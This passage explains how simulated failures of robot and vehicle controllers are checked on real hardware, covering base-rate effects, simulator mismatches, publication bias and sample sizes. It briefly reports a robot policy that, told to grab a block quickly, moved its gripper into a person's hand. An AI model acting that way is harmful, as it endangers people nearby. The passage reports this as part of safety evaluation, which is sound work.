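Sohail and colleagues report that simulation detected 67% of the real failures. That figure depends on their choice of equal numbers of failing and safe patterns. The same two error rates would give 82% if 70% of the simulated runs had failed, and 18% if 10% had failed.

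The simulator may not account for all of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so a pattern that was harmless on the oval could push the rover off the real track. The two settings also used different definitions of leaving the track. Finally, every pattern came from a search for ones that disturb the steering, so even the "safe" patterns may have been close to causing a failure. In the car study, by contrast, the clearly safe cases had only other safe cases near them.

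### Testing where a crash is unlikely

Reproducing a predicted failure on a real machine can damage it or injure someone, so testers may choose the cases that look safest. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes real trials of a stunt in which a car reverses and then spins to face the other way. The trials were run at only about 6 metres per second, in a region where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn.

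Even these cautious trials exposed a fault in the simulator, because the researchers compared measurements as well as outcomes. The simulated peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, but the simulated peak roll was about a tenth of the real value. The two simulated values can't both be right, since a car that accelerates harder sideways also leans more. A simulator that understates roll could miss a rollover at higher speed.

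Rebuilding a scene with props can also reduce the danger. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests where a video model predicted what a robot would do in edited scenes. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand. The researchers recreated such scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour the model had predicted. This confirms those failures, but replaying only predicted failures cannot show how many others the model misses.

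Hardware tests can also guide redesigns. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed robots that had to cross a course. Some designs succeeded in simulation but failed on the real course. The agents revised those designs using feedback from the hardware, and one round of revision fixed most of each agent's failures.

### From single cases to a rate

These studies show that some simulated failures also occur in physical tests and that a good diagnosis can lead to a better design. They don't show how often either happens for controllers in general, because the car study covers one scenario and the rover study covers one robot on one task. Successful tests may also be more likely to be published. Suppose 20 teams replay simulated failures on hardware and ten reproduce them. If nine of those ten teams and two of the other ten publish their results, the published success rate is 82% instead of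 50%.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 studies combine measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Realistic simulated camera images do not establish that the simulated car fails in the same situations as the real one. Correcting a known simulator flaw may also do little to bring its results closer to those of physical tests. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that removing successes caused by faulty simulated contact left the ranking of eight robot models unchanged, including the pairs that the simulator ranked differently from tests on the real robot.

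To measure false confidence directly, testers would have to test on hardware a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 passes and no failures to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail on hardware. In the car study, each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, so 300 runs would take 50 to 75 hours for that one intersection.
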